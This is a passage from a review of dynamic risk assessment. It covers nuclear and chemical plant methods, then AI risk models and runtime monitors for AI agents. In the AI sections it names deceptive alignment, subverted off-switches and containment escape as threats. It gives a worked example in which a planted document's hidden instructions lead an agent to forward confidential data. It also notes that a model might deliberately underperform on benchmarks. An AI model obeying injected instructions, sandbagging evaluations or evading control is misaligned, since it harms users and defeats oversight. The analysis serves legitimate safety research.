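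The transition table does not account for how long a tank has been degraded. A degraded tank has a 5% chance of running away in the next minute whether it degraded a minute ago or an hour ago, although a real tank would have been heating up all that time. Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets*, point out that Markov chains, which work this way, suit only components with exponential lifetimes, meaning that the chance of failure does not change with age. An analyst can split the degraded state into several stages, but each stage needs more probabilities. Nuclear engineers often calculate the heating instead.

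### Dynamic event trees

In an ordinary event tree, the analyst decides beforehand which barriers come into play and in what order. In a reactor accident, both depend on the physics. Whether a relief valve has to open at all depends on the pressure, which depends on which pumps ran earlier and for how long. A dynamic event tree leaves the sequence to a plant simulator:

1. The simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and water levels forward from the initiating event.
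2. When conditions call on a component, a second program, the driver, stops the simulation and copies it. In one copy the valve opens, and in the other it sticks. The driver divides the probability between them.
3. Each copy runs on with its own physics until it reaches another branching point or the end of the simulated period.
4. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all the branches with the same outcome.

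Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* explains that branches in a dynamic event tree appear only when they are physically appropriate, and that the order of events depends less on the analyst's judgement.

The standard test case is a station blackout, in which a nuclear plant loses all its alternating-current power and has only batteries left. O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, sort its branching points into four groups:

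- failures on demand, such as a relief valve that does not open when the pressure passes a set point, or does not close again afterwards;
- events spread over time, such as the return of outside power, or the batteries running out at some point between two and eight hours;
- operator actions, such as starting by hand a pump that did not start automatically;
- failures that depend on physical conditions, such as the gradual failure of a seal on a coolant pump.

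The simulation calculates how many times the relief valve operates during the accident, which a fixed tree leaves out. Suppose the valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking each time it operates. If the pressure rises and falls a hundred times, the chance that the valve sticks at some point is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

*Contribution Analysis of Uncertainty Parameters in MAAP5 Dynamic Event Tree Simulation* (Kinoshita, 2026) simulates a blackout at the Zion plant in Illinois. The backup steam-driven feedwater pumps have also failed, so the core will melt unless power returns. Without power, core damage begins after 13,968 seconds (3 hours 53 minutes), and molten debris starts falling to the bottom of the reactor vessel after 17,292 seconds (4 hours 48 minutes).

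| Power returns after | Condition of the core by then | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 s | Undamaged | The core cools and escapes damage |
| 15,000 s or 17,000 s | Damaged, with the debris still in place | Water returns, but the debris stays very hot; none falls |
| 19,000 s | Debris collecting at the bottom of the vessel | The fall of debris stops and the vessel holds |
| Never | Melting continues | The vessel fails |

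An ordinary event tree would branch only once here, on whether power comes back. In the simulation, the same repair leads to quite different outcomes depending on when it happens, all within 100 minutes.

To turn these times into a risk, Kinoshita takes the chance that power is still out after t hours to be e^(−t), which is about 5% after three hours. Core damage then depends on how long the core can last. That time is itself uncertain, because the simulator contains many physical quantities that nobody knows exactly. Kinoshita varied 31 of them at random across 93 runs. Core damage began as early as 2 hours 20 minutes and as late as 3 hours 57 minutes, and the difference changes the estimated frequency of core damage by a factor of five. The physics alone is therefore a substantial source of uncertainty, even with every equipment failure rate held fixed. (The paper gives the frequency as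 between 6.2 and 31 in a million. The inputs it lists yield 0.62 to 3.1 in a million, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio of five is unaffected.)

The tree can also include a simulated crew. LaChance, Cardoni and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Model Development and Application*, connected a reactor simulator to a model of control-room operators and applied the combination to a blackout at the Surry plant in Virginia. The simulated operators read instruments and follow the plant's written emergency procedures and coded rules of thumb. They can, for example, adjust a valve that controls how much water the steam-driven pump delivers to the steam generators. When the batteries run out, the valve stays where the operators last left it. If it is too far open, the steam generators overfill and the pump trips. If it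 is not open far enough, the generators boil dry and the reactor loses its cooling. A sensible adjustment can therefore cause a failure hours later, and the type of failure depends on when the batteries run out.

This method comes closer than any other in nuclear risk assessment to modelling an agent that observes, decides and acts. But such models tend to include only some kinds of operator error. In the benchmark by O'Leary and colleagues, operators can respond late or forget a step, but they never take a wrong action. According to the paper, this restriction is common in studies of human reliability.

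### Tools and computing costs

The best-known drivers are ADAPT (Sandia and Ohio State University), RAVEN (Idaho National Laboratory), ADS-IDAC (University of Maryland) and MCDET (the German reactor safety organisation GRS). They control separate accident simulators such as MELCOR, MAAP5 and RELAP5. For example, *CANDU Station Blackout D-PSA with RAVEN and TRACE Software* (Vododokhov, Erlandson and Novog, 2025) pairs RAVEN with the simulator TRACE to study a blackout at a Canadian-designed reactor.

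MCDET handles continuous quantities, such as the time a pump stops, differently from the other methods. It draws a random set of values, grows a whole tree from them, and then repeats with another set (Parhizkar, 2022, *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). A plant can keep its existing risk model when it adopts dynamic methods. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Classical PRA* (2024) links EMRALD, a dynamic modelling tool, to SAPHIRE, a standard program for fault trees and event trees.

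The main obstacle is the number of branches. Ten components that either work or fail make 1,024 combinations. If each can fail in any of five time slots, or not at all, there are about 60 million combinations, and each may need its own simulation.

*Recent Analysis and Capability Enhancements to the ADAPT Dynamic Event Tree Driver* (Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir, 2018) gives figures for an accident in which valves between a high-pressure and a low-pressure system open by mistake. At one stage ADAPT had finished 217,365 of the 480,301 branches it had identified, and only about 200 had reached the end of the simulated day. Completing 66,076 jobs, each an attempt to run one branch, took 27.5 days on a cluster of 11 machines. The same number of jobs still took 4.7 days with up to 3,000 processor cores on Sandia's supercomputers, because ADAPT could not launch jobs fast enough to keep the cores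 busy. The data for the tree filled 30 terabytes.

Analysts can save time by dropping branches whose probability falls below a cut-off. But many improbable branches can add up to a substantial risk, and Parhizkar notes that cut-offs make one older family of dynamic methods underestimate the probability of failure. The methods are also difficult to compare because earlier studies each used a different test case, which is why O'Leary and colleagues proposed their benchmark.

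### Diagnosing a reactor accident

Operators can't wait days for a simulation during an accident, but engineers can run the simulations years in advance and store the results in a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN), which takes little time to update. *Building and using dynamic risk-informed diagnosis procedures for severe accidents* (Groth, Denman and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype for a generic sodium-cooled reactor. It covers a loss of coolant flow and a surge in power when an earthquake shakes the control rods.

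The team first grew a dynamic event tree with 7,188 simulations, each covering 48 hours. It then divided the 48 hours into 96 time steps and sorted each of 12 plant measurements, such as coolant temperature, into three bins. For each of 108 combinations of equipment states, the network stores the probability of finding each measurement in each bin at each step, which makes

12 × 3 × 108 × 96 = 373,248 probabilities

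Probabilities for equipment failures came from a safety document for a similar reactor design and from expert judgement.

In the first example, an operator enters two coolant temperatures, taken 66 and 82 minutes into the accident, that both fall in the middle bin. They raise the probability of a total loss of flow from 1.7 in 100 billion to about 96%. In the second, five high temperatures in the pool of cooler sodium leave the cause uncertain, with a 19% chance of a total loss of flow and an 81% chance of none. A low pool temperature later in the first hour raises the probability of a total loss to more than 99.8%.

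The 96% is somewhat doubtful. To reach it from such a small prior, the two temperature readings together must be about 1.5 trillion times as likely under a total loss of flow as under normal flow, or roughly a million times each. Counting outcomes in 7,188 simulations cannot establish a ratio that large, so the result probably depends on the tiny probability the software assigns to combinations that never occurred in the simulations. The prior is also doubtful because it is calculated as if the reactor's four pumps fail independently, although a single power failure could stop all of them.

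Some of the tables also contain apparent errors. The model gives a 1% chance of full pressure with one pump out of action but 70% with two out, which must be a mistake. The simulated depth of the sodium pool ranges up to 100,000 metres, evidently because a simulation went wrong. The three depth bins have equal widths, so every realistic depth falls into the lowest one and the depth gauge can't help with diagnosis. Groth and colleagues attribute the gauge's low diagnostic value to the absence of leaks from their set of accidents, which may also be a reason. They did notice the same problem with fuel temperature, where one extreme sequence dominated the bins.

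The network is also less dynamic than the tank example. Equipment either fails at the start or works throughout, so the hidden state never changes. Time enters only through the sensor tables, which specify what a reading should look like 66 minutes into each kind of accident. An operator would therefore need to know when the accident began. The network also has no link between one temperature and the next. In the second diagnosis, the pool cools by at least 390 degrees in less than half an hour, and the network handles these readings like any others.

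None of these faults is fundamental, and the team presents the model as a proof of concept. Perhaps the most useful result is the ranking of instruments by importance. Coolant and pool temperatures ranked highest, as the team's nuclear engineers expected. A designer could use such a ranking to decide which sensors to protect against heat and radiation.

In an earlier study that Parhizkar describes, Jones and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of network more directly. They compared the accuracy of four versions: with all the plant measurements, with none, without the most informative one, and without the least informative one. Such a comparison can show how much each sensor contributes to a diagnosis, but when the accidents are simulated, it can't show whether a real reactor would behave the same way.

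### Risk monitors at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants already recalculate their risk from day to day by a simpler method. A program called a risk monitor uses the plant's ordinary fault trees and event trees but changes their inputs as equipment goes out of service. When technicians take a pump apart, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) becomes 1, and the program recalculates the frequency of core damage.

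Suppose a plant suffers some disturbance once in ten years on average, and either of two backup pumps can deal with it. Each pump is unavailable 1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this cause is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

With one pump out for maintenance, the core damage frequency is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, a hundred times the 0.00001 per year with both pumps available. If the work lasts three days, the added probability of core damage is (0.001 − 0.00001) × 3/365, or about 8 in a million. The NRC uses the same arithmetic to score a fault after the event. A risk monitor lets the plant calculate the risk before the work starts and postpone the job if, for instance, the other pump is due for a test.

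Miller, Hess and Smith (2020), in *R&D Roadmap to Enhance Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools*, describe how far American plants rely on such calculations. Under one regulatory programme, the risk model helps determine how long safety equipment may stay out of service, so staff have to run it again whenever conditions change. The most common complaint is that the models are slow. Fire models are especially slow because they contain far more scenarios than models of ordinary equipment failures. A satisfactory result can take several days, and maintenance sometimes has to wait for it.

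Some time-saving shortcuts limit where the models apply. Many programs add the probabilities of alternative failures and ignore the overlap between them. For two failures with a probability of 0.01 each, the sum is 0.02 and the exact answer is 0.0199, so the error is small. If an earthquake gives each a probability of 0.6, the sum is 1.2, which is impossible, and the exact answer is 0.84.

Unlike a DBN, a risk monitor takes the list of unavailable equipment as given and does not infer hidden conditions from sensor readings. If a valve sticks and nobody notices, the monitor still uses the valve's average PFD. It therefore estimates the risk from planned maintenance and known breakdowns well, but it would have helped at Bhopal only if somebody had recorded in it that the pipe was missing and the refrigerator was idle.

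### Wearing barriers and chemical plants

Chemical engineers have put more effort into tracking barriers as they wear out. The valve in the first section develops a hidden fault once in five years on average. If technicians test it every year, its PFD averages about 9% over the year, rising from zero just after a successful test to 18% just before the next.

The pattern matters when an accident requires two such valves to fail. If technicians test both on the same day, the valves' chances of being out of action peak together, and the average chance that both are out of action is 1.15%. Testing them six months apart reduces it to 0.74%, with no additional tests. Multiplying the two yearly averages gives 0.88%, which is wrong for both schedules.

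*Dynamic-risk-informed safety barrier management* (Yuan, Reniers and Yang, 2023) simulates a bow-tie in Simulink, a graphical modelling program. Each event, barrier and consequence is a block that passes its probability to the next. The simulation can update the barriers' failure probabilities using periodic tests, continuous monitoring of the equipment's condition, and near misses. It runs many times with randomly drawn inputs to estimate how much uncertainty in the data affects the result, then searches for the set of barrier improvements that reduces risk most cheaply. The paper demonstrates the procedure on an illustrative case study.

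Chati, Zerrouki and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Furnace System Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, applied a DBN to a furnace in a gas treatment unit at Hassi R'mel in Algeria. They converted a bow-tie diagram covering several operating states of the equipment into a network in which the failure probabilities of causes and barriers change as near misses accumulate. According to the abstract, the case study "validates the model's capability to provide real-time risk assessment updates". The abstract doesn't show that these updates are accurate, since it gives no error rate and mentions no comparison with what later happened at the furnace.

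Other researchers work directly from instrument readings. *Real Time Risk Monitoring in a Processing System using Bayesian Networks* (Butt, 2019) calculates risk from measurements such as flow rate. *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Process Operations* (Adedigba, 2017) uses a neural network to estimate failure probabilities in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which engineers commonly test monitoring methods. Adedigba also applies related models to past accidents at the Anacortes and Richmond refineries in the United States. When the hidden condition is a continuous quantity such as temperature, engineers can use a Kalman filter, which follows the same cycle of prediction and correction as the tank example. Yuan and colleagues cite one study that used a Kalman filter to estimate how far a chemical process system had degraded, and two that did so with other statistical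 methods.

### How well has anyone checked the predictions?

The case for applying these models to autonomous AI agents depends partly on how well they have worked in chemical and nuclear safety, and there is little evidence on that.

| Work | Data | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Groth and colleagues, reactor diagnosis | Simulated accidents; failure probabilities from a design document and judgement | Engineers' expectations about which sensors matter |
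| Kinoshita, blackout timing | Simulated accidents | Results from a different simulator |
| LaChance and colleagues, blackout with operators | Simulated accidents and a simulated crew | A demonstration that the linked programs interact |
| Yuan and colleagues, wearing barriers | An illustrative case | A demonstration that the method runs |
| Chati and colleagues, furnace | A real furnace; the abstract does not specify the data | No comparison with later events in the abstract |
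| Adedigba, process plants | A simulated benchmark plant and past accidents | Accidents that had already happened |
| Risk monitors, as Miller and colleagues describe them | Failure and test records from working plants | Core damage is too rare for a direct check |

The table contains no forecast made in advance and then compared with events. Agreement between two simulators, as in Kinoshita's study, is some evidence of accuracy because separate programs are unlikely to share every coding error, but they may well share assumptions about how a core melts. Studies of past accidents have the same weakness as Kalantarnia's work on Texas City, because the modeller already knows which scenario to include.

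Nuclear risk monitors have the best data, but their main output, core damage frequency, is nearly impossible to test. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by the Electric Power Research Institute that the average core damage frequency of American plants fell about tenfold in 30 years. That figure comes from the plants' own risk models, so it cannot confirm them. The operating record cannot confirm them either. A fleet of 100 reactors with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year would have, on average, one such accident in a thousand years. If the true frequency were ten times as high, the fleet would still have an 82% chance of going 20 years without one.

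Predictions about more common events are easier to check. When the filter for the tank estimates about an 80% probability of a degraded state, a technician can inspect the cooling system. In 200 such inspections, technicians should find about 160 faults. If they find only 60, the tables are wrong, and the plant has learned this without an accident. Technicians also need to inspect the system after low estimates, because otherwise they won't discover the faults that the model misses.

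## Bow-ties and probabilistic risk assessments drawn up for AI

Researchers have carried static methods over to AI more completely than dynamic ones. They have drawn bow-ties and scenario tables for AI systems and filled them with probabilities, which come mostly from expert judgement because failure records are lacking.

### A bow-tie for loss of human control

The AI risk model that most closely copies a plant bow-tie is in a preprint from June 2026. Its top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI. The preprint estimates the probability of that event by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

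The left side of the bow-tie has six threats. For each one, the analysts take the probability that it arises by 2070 and multiply it by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of every barrier against it, as Sibilski did for tank 610.

| Threat | Probability of arising | Barriers and their PFDs | Probability of passing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.6; limits on computing power 0.4; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.016 |
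| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Tests and audits 0.5; international governance 0.55; limits on computing power 0.4 | 0.020 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6; monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Values that nobody can correct any more | 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55; monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Subverted off-switches | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; spare off-switches 0.6; limits on computing power 0.4 | 0.022 |
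| Malicious use | 0.10 | Access control 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

Alignment techniques are methods for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves as intended during training while pursuing some other goal. The last column adds up to 0.124 before rounding. The published figure is slightly higher because the analysts gave each input a range, and several of the threat ranges extend further up than down.

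Adding the paths treats the threats as mutually exclusive, which they are not, since a deceptive model may well seek power too. This makes little difference here, because the total would be 11.8% if the six paths were independent.

The barriers are weak by plant standards. On paper, three barriers here cut the risk by a factor of six to nine, compared with a factor of a thousand for three barriers at Bhopal. The smaller reduction may be realistic, but the evidence for the individual figures is thin. The appendix lists a source for each figure, often with a note that the number isn't in the source and the analysts inferred it. The 0.6 for containment, for instance, rests partly on a web page about role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk a human guard into releasing it.

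The analysts also report that their result agrees with expert estimates of the risk from AI. This agreement is weak support, because they based many of the inputs on the surveys and books that those estimates came from.

### Why the interval is too narrow

An interval of three percentage points is surprisingly narrow for a forecast that reaches to 2070. The analysts combined their uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. They drew each input independently, so high values for some threats tended to partly offset low values for others, which narrowed the interval.

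That would be reasonable if each input were uncertain for a separate reason. But someone who underestimates how quickly AI will become dangerous has probably underestimated several of the threats at once.

In the preprint's sensitivity test, setting all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gave a result of 8.2%, and setting them to the top gave 17.9%. That spread is three times as wide as the stated interval, even with the barriers held fixed. Moving the barriers to their limits as well gives 4.3% and 30%. These figures are extremes, not a 90% interval, but they show better than the stated interval how little the inputs constrain the result.

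Some barriers also appear on more than one path. "Scalable alignment techniques" are counted as a separate barrier on three of the six paths, although they are presumably the same techniques. If they work or fail together, the probability of losing control is about 6.6% when they work and 19.5% when they fail. The average is still 12.4%, so counting them separately does not bias the total, but it hides how much the risk depends on one barrier. Dependence between barriers on the same path is more serious because it raises the total.

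On two of those paths, deceptive alignment and uncorrectable values, the barrier overlaps with the threat. The analysis classifies both as alignment failures, which means alignment techniques have already failed by the time they occur, so it makes little sense to give those techniques a 55% chance of stopping them. Setting the techniques' PFD to 1 on these two paths raises the total to 17.6%, well outside the published interval.

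The preprint ranks the barriers by how much they affect the result, with alignment techniques first, governance and off-switches in the middle, and access control last. This ranking depends heavily on how many paths the diagram places each barrier on. Every barrier has a range of 0.1 either side of its central value, so a barrier on three paths will usually change the total more than a barrier on one. The ranking is therefore not evidence about where policymakers should spend money.

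### What the severity score measures

The right side of the bow-tie has six consequences, from economic breakdown (severity 7 out of 10) to human extinction or disempowerment (10). Each has two or three barriers of its own. The abstract reports an expected severity of 1.85 "conditional on the top event" and cites this as evidence that mitigation works in most scenarios.

The methods section defines the score differently. The analysts multiply the probability of the top event by the PFDs of the barriers and by the severity, then add the six results. The appendix has enough numbers to check which definition they used. Without the probability of the top event, the sum is 14.1, which is off the ten-point scale. Multiplying by that probability, 0.128, gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85. The score therefore already accounts for the 87% chance that control is never lost and is not conditional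 on losing it.

After a loss of control, each of the six consequences has a 22% to 39% chance of getting past its barriers. If the barriers are independent, the chance that at least one consequence gets through is about 85%. The mildest of the six has a severity score of 7.

The score's interval, 1.75 to 1.96, is proportionally narrower than the top event's, so the analysts probably multiplied by a fixed value for the top event and left out its uncertainty.

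### PRA for AI: pathways and broad bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) presents a framework, PRA for AI, that deliberately gives up precision for broader coverage. The framework comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and is a workbook that assessors fill in.

The assessors build scenarios by working through a list of the system's "aspects". Three kinds of aspect can start a pathway to harm: capabilities, specialist knowledge, and affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act. The fourth kind is the parts of society that could be harmed. For each aspect, the assessors ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same.

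They also look for hazards where the system fails at something people want and hazards where it succeeds at something people don't want. A fault tree for a plant consists almost entirely of the first sort, because a part such as a valve doesn't create a hazard by working too well.

One of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples involves an agent that adds outside documents to a database and searches it later:

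1. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions.
2. The agent processes the document and stores it.
3. During a routine query, the agent retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
4. It forwards confidential data to an outsider.

Assessors can trace such a pathway with an event tree or a fault tree. They then place the outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The most likely band covers probabilities from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the least likely covers those below 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

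To choose the likelihood band, assessors split the scenario into steps. The simplest version has three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

Test results enter as evidence for individual steps. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. Suppose the capability exists with probability 0.8, somebody is sure to try to misuse it, and misuse leads to serious harm one time in 1,000. Then the probability of harm is

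0.8 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,200. But the 30% is a rate per attempt. An attacker with ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97, which raises the result to about 1 in 1,300. Both answers lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so a band that wide would absorb the mistake. With a hundred attackers and several filters it might not. Wisakanto and colleagues accordingly tell assessors to consider how often each step has an opportunity to occur. The June 2026 bow-tie doesn't address this, although a containment system could face many escape attempts before 2070.

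When a team does the assessment, its members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning wherever they disagree widely. They report the highest estimate that remains after this comparison. The report card likewise shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, so that averaging does not hide a severe pathway.

The drawback is that nobody adds up the probabilities of the pathways, as analysts would in a nuclear PRA. If a hundred separate pathways lead to the same harm, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total probability is about 1 in 100, but the card would still show the level for 1 in 10,000.

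Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks as an optional part of this framework, for groups of related pathways where one piece of evidence bears on several scenarios. The rest of the assessment describes risk at a single point in time, and the developer repeats it after a major model update, a newly discovered exploit or a jump in a warning measure. When the paper appeared, the workbook was still in early user testing.

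### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, aims for actual figures. In its approach, set out by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the risk of misuse has four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Now suppose AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 15 attempts, 3% and $600,000. No factor has grown by more than half, yet the expected damage is $32.4 million, more than three times as much. Separating the factors lets defenders see whether AI mainly increases the number of attacks or makes each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

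The team first chose scenarios by combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack. This gave 560 possibilities, from which it kept a small set of plausible ones, most of them with historical precedents. It then used incident reports and case studies to estimate the risk of each scenario without AI, and had a specialist review the figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, but few of the plant studies did anything similar.

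The next step connects the risk to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. Experts look at a task and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step of the attack if it had access to an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the team interpolates between their estimates. When a new model comes out, the team can use its benchmark score to update the risk estimate without interviewing the experts again.

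Experts can spend up to a month of part-time work on a single risk model. They estimate alone, discuss their differences, and estimate again. The researchers also tried replacing them with a language model that plays five different cybersecurity experts, which saves a lot of work.

A Bayesian network combines the answers. Its nodes are steps of the attack, joined by AND and OR gates as in the converted bow-ties for plants. A third gate, CHOICE, covers cases where an attacker must pick one route and give up the others. The network covers one year and has no time steps. (The printed formula for the AND gate has a slip. Read literally, it makes a step certain when none of its requirements has been met. The formula for a whole path, a simple product, is correct.)

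This simulation improves on the June 2026 bow-tie by taking all the inputs for each run from the same expert. If one expert is pessimistic about everything and another is optimistic about everything, the final spread of results reflects their disagreement. However, the simulation still treats some related inputs as independent. For example, the number of attackers does not rise with the probability of success, although easier crimes should attract more criminals.

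The network also does not account for attack routes that the team failed to list. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term for such routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems at the time of the study than without AI. The estimates were significantly higher again for a system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks used. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently benefit either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

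The nine human experts who worked on one of these models disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems. Experts simulated by a language model gave probabilities close to the humans', but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and with more confidence. Replacing people with a language model could therefore lower the estimated risk and narrow its uncertainty interval.

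Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The direction of the results is more credible than their size, but both come from expert judgement rather than counts of attacks.

The method has two further limits for AI agents. First, its risk models describe people misusing AI, and SaferAI has not yet tested it in depth on an AI that acts against its operators' wishes, where there would be no risk "without AI" to serve as a baseline. Second, if an AI model deliberately underperforms on benchmarks, every risk estimate that depends on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would outweigh any other input.

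### Fixed limits alongside probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI paper, compares five established industries and finds that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. These requirements are pass-or-fail and apply however unlikely the accident in question is.

| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probabilities |
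|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a coolant leak combined with the worst single equipment failure | Frequency of core damage and of releases |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of hazards |
| Finance | A bank must get through regulators' stress tests | Probability of losses above a limit |
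| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new technology without a record |

The finding is weakest for cybersecurity. A severity score helps staff decide what to fix first, but it doesn't guarantee that a network can withstand an attack. Cybersecurity is also the industry most like AI safety, because attackers adapt to its defences.

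The submarine programme is the strictest. It certifies a boat only on evidence that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or testing, which rules out probabilistic risk assessments.

Touzet and colleagues want AI to have both elements, but they argue developers cannot yet supply the fixed one. Nuclear engineers can list the accidents a reactor must survive and use physics to predict what it will do. Developers train an AI model on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they can't derive its behaviour this way. A general-purpose model can also end up in so many situations that nobody can list every credible accident. It may find ways around a rule that seemed to have no loopholes, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

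Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that for some harms the probability must be zero. The industries they studied do not achieve that. A reactor that can withstand every accident it was designed for can still melt down in one it wasn't, as happened at Fukushima. A fixed requirement ensures that a system survives a specified test, which is valuable but falls far short of guaranteeing zero risk.

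The obstacle also seems smaller for AI agents than for the models inside them. An agent works through tools, accounts and network connections, and much of this is ordinary software. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can analyse such software component by component, but not a neural network. A company could therefore require that a coding agent hold no password for the customer database, and check this without understanding the model. Such a rule covers only the ways of reaching the data that somebody thought of, but it does not depend on a probability of failure on demand (PFD) that nobody can measure.

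According to Touzet and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for AI developers published in July 2025, explicitly calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Murray and colleagues list its four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Leading AI companies usually test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and add safeguards if it has. SaferAI goes further by treating a capability score as an input to a risk model, which must also include a path from the capability to some harm and an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is.

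### Are rough numbers better than none?

One argument for using numbers is that they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage stays flat, its makers have to explain why. A prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute. Experts can also use numbers to find the step on which they disagree, and regulators can use them to set limits. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

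A rough estimate may be enough to decide whether to act against the worst harms. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that even a small and very uncertain probability of a global catastrophe can justify action, because the harm would be so large.

Touzet and colleagues favour quantification, but warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. They also warn about convenient statistical assumptions. For example, a simple model might treat a hundred failed phishing attempts as evidence that the next will fail too, although the attacker has learned from each failure. A number can also discourage people from asking what the model leaves out. The navy responds by keeping such estimates out of certification, which it can do because it has materials tests and dive records to use instead.

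The June 2026 bow-tie compares its result of 12.8% with the one-in-a-million level that some government departments treat as negligible. Any result between 4% and 30% would lead to the same conclusion. The decimal place and the narrow interval matter only for finer decisions, such as whether a new safeguard that lowers the result from 12.8% to 11.5% is worth its cost. The inputs cannot support a comparison that fine. A broad band would have made that limit obvious without weakening the case for taking the risk seriously.

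## Monitors that estimate an AI agent's risk while it works

A few research teams have built monitors that estimate, after each step an agent takes, how likely the agent is to cause harm in later steps. Researchers first tried the approach on vehicles. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) ran a bow-tie live on a simulated self-driving car. The threats were pedestrians and other vehicles in the road, and the top event was approaching an obstacle too fast. The barriers were the neural network that drove the car and an automatic emergency brake.

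Each barrier's probability of working depends on current conditions. Rain makes the emergency brake less reliable by adding noise to the radar, and a blurred or covered camera makes the neural network less reliable. Every time the car processes new images, the program looks up these probabilities and multiplies them through the bow-tie, which takes 0.3 milliseconds. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently.

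Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated drives, a more direct check than most of the plant studies made. The changing estimates fit the collisions better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, even though the team had calculated the fixed rate from the same collisions. Above one collision per minute, the estimates tended to be too high.

The designer of a monitor must first decide what to measure, because an agent that works with files and emails has no obvious equivalent of a car's speed or its distance to the nearest obstacle.

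### SafetyDrift: from tool calls to a probability

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves its notes to a file and sends the summary, including raw customer data, through an external mail service. A monitor that checked each action separately would probably approve all of them. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift and try to predict it.

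Their monitor describes the agent's situation with three variables:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials);
- tool power, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network);
- reversibility, whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Twelve rules, applied in order, turn the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated.

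| Situation | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Internal data, reading only | Safe |
| Sensitive data, reading only | Mild |
| Credentials, reading only | Elevated |
| Credentials, and the agent has run code | Critical |
| Sensitive data, network use, an action that can be undone | Critical |
| Sensitive data, network use, an action that cannot be undone | Violated |

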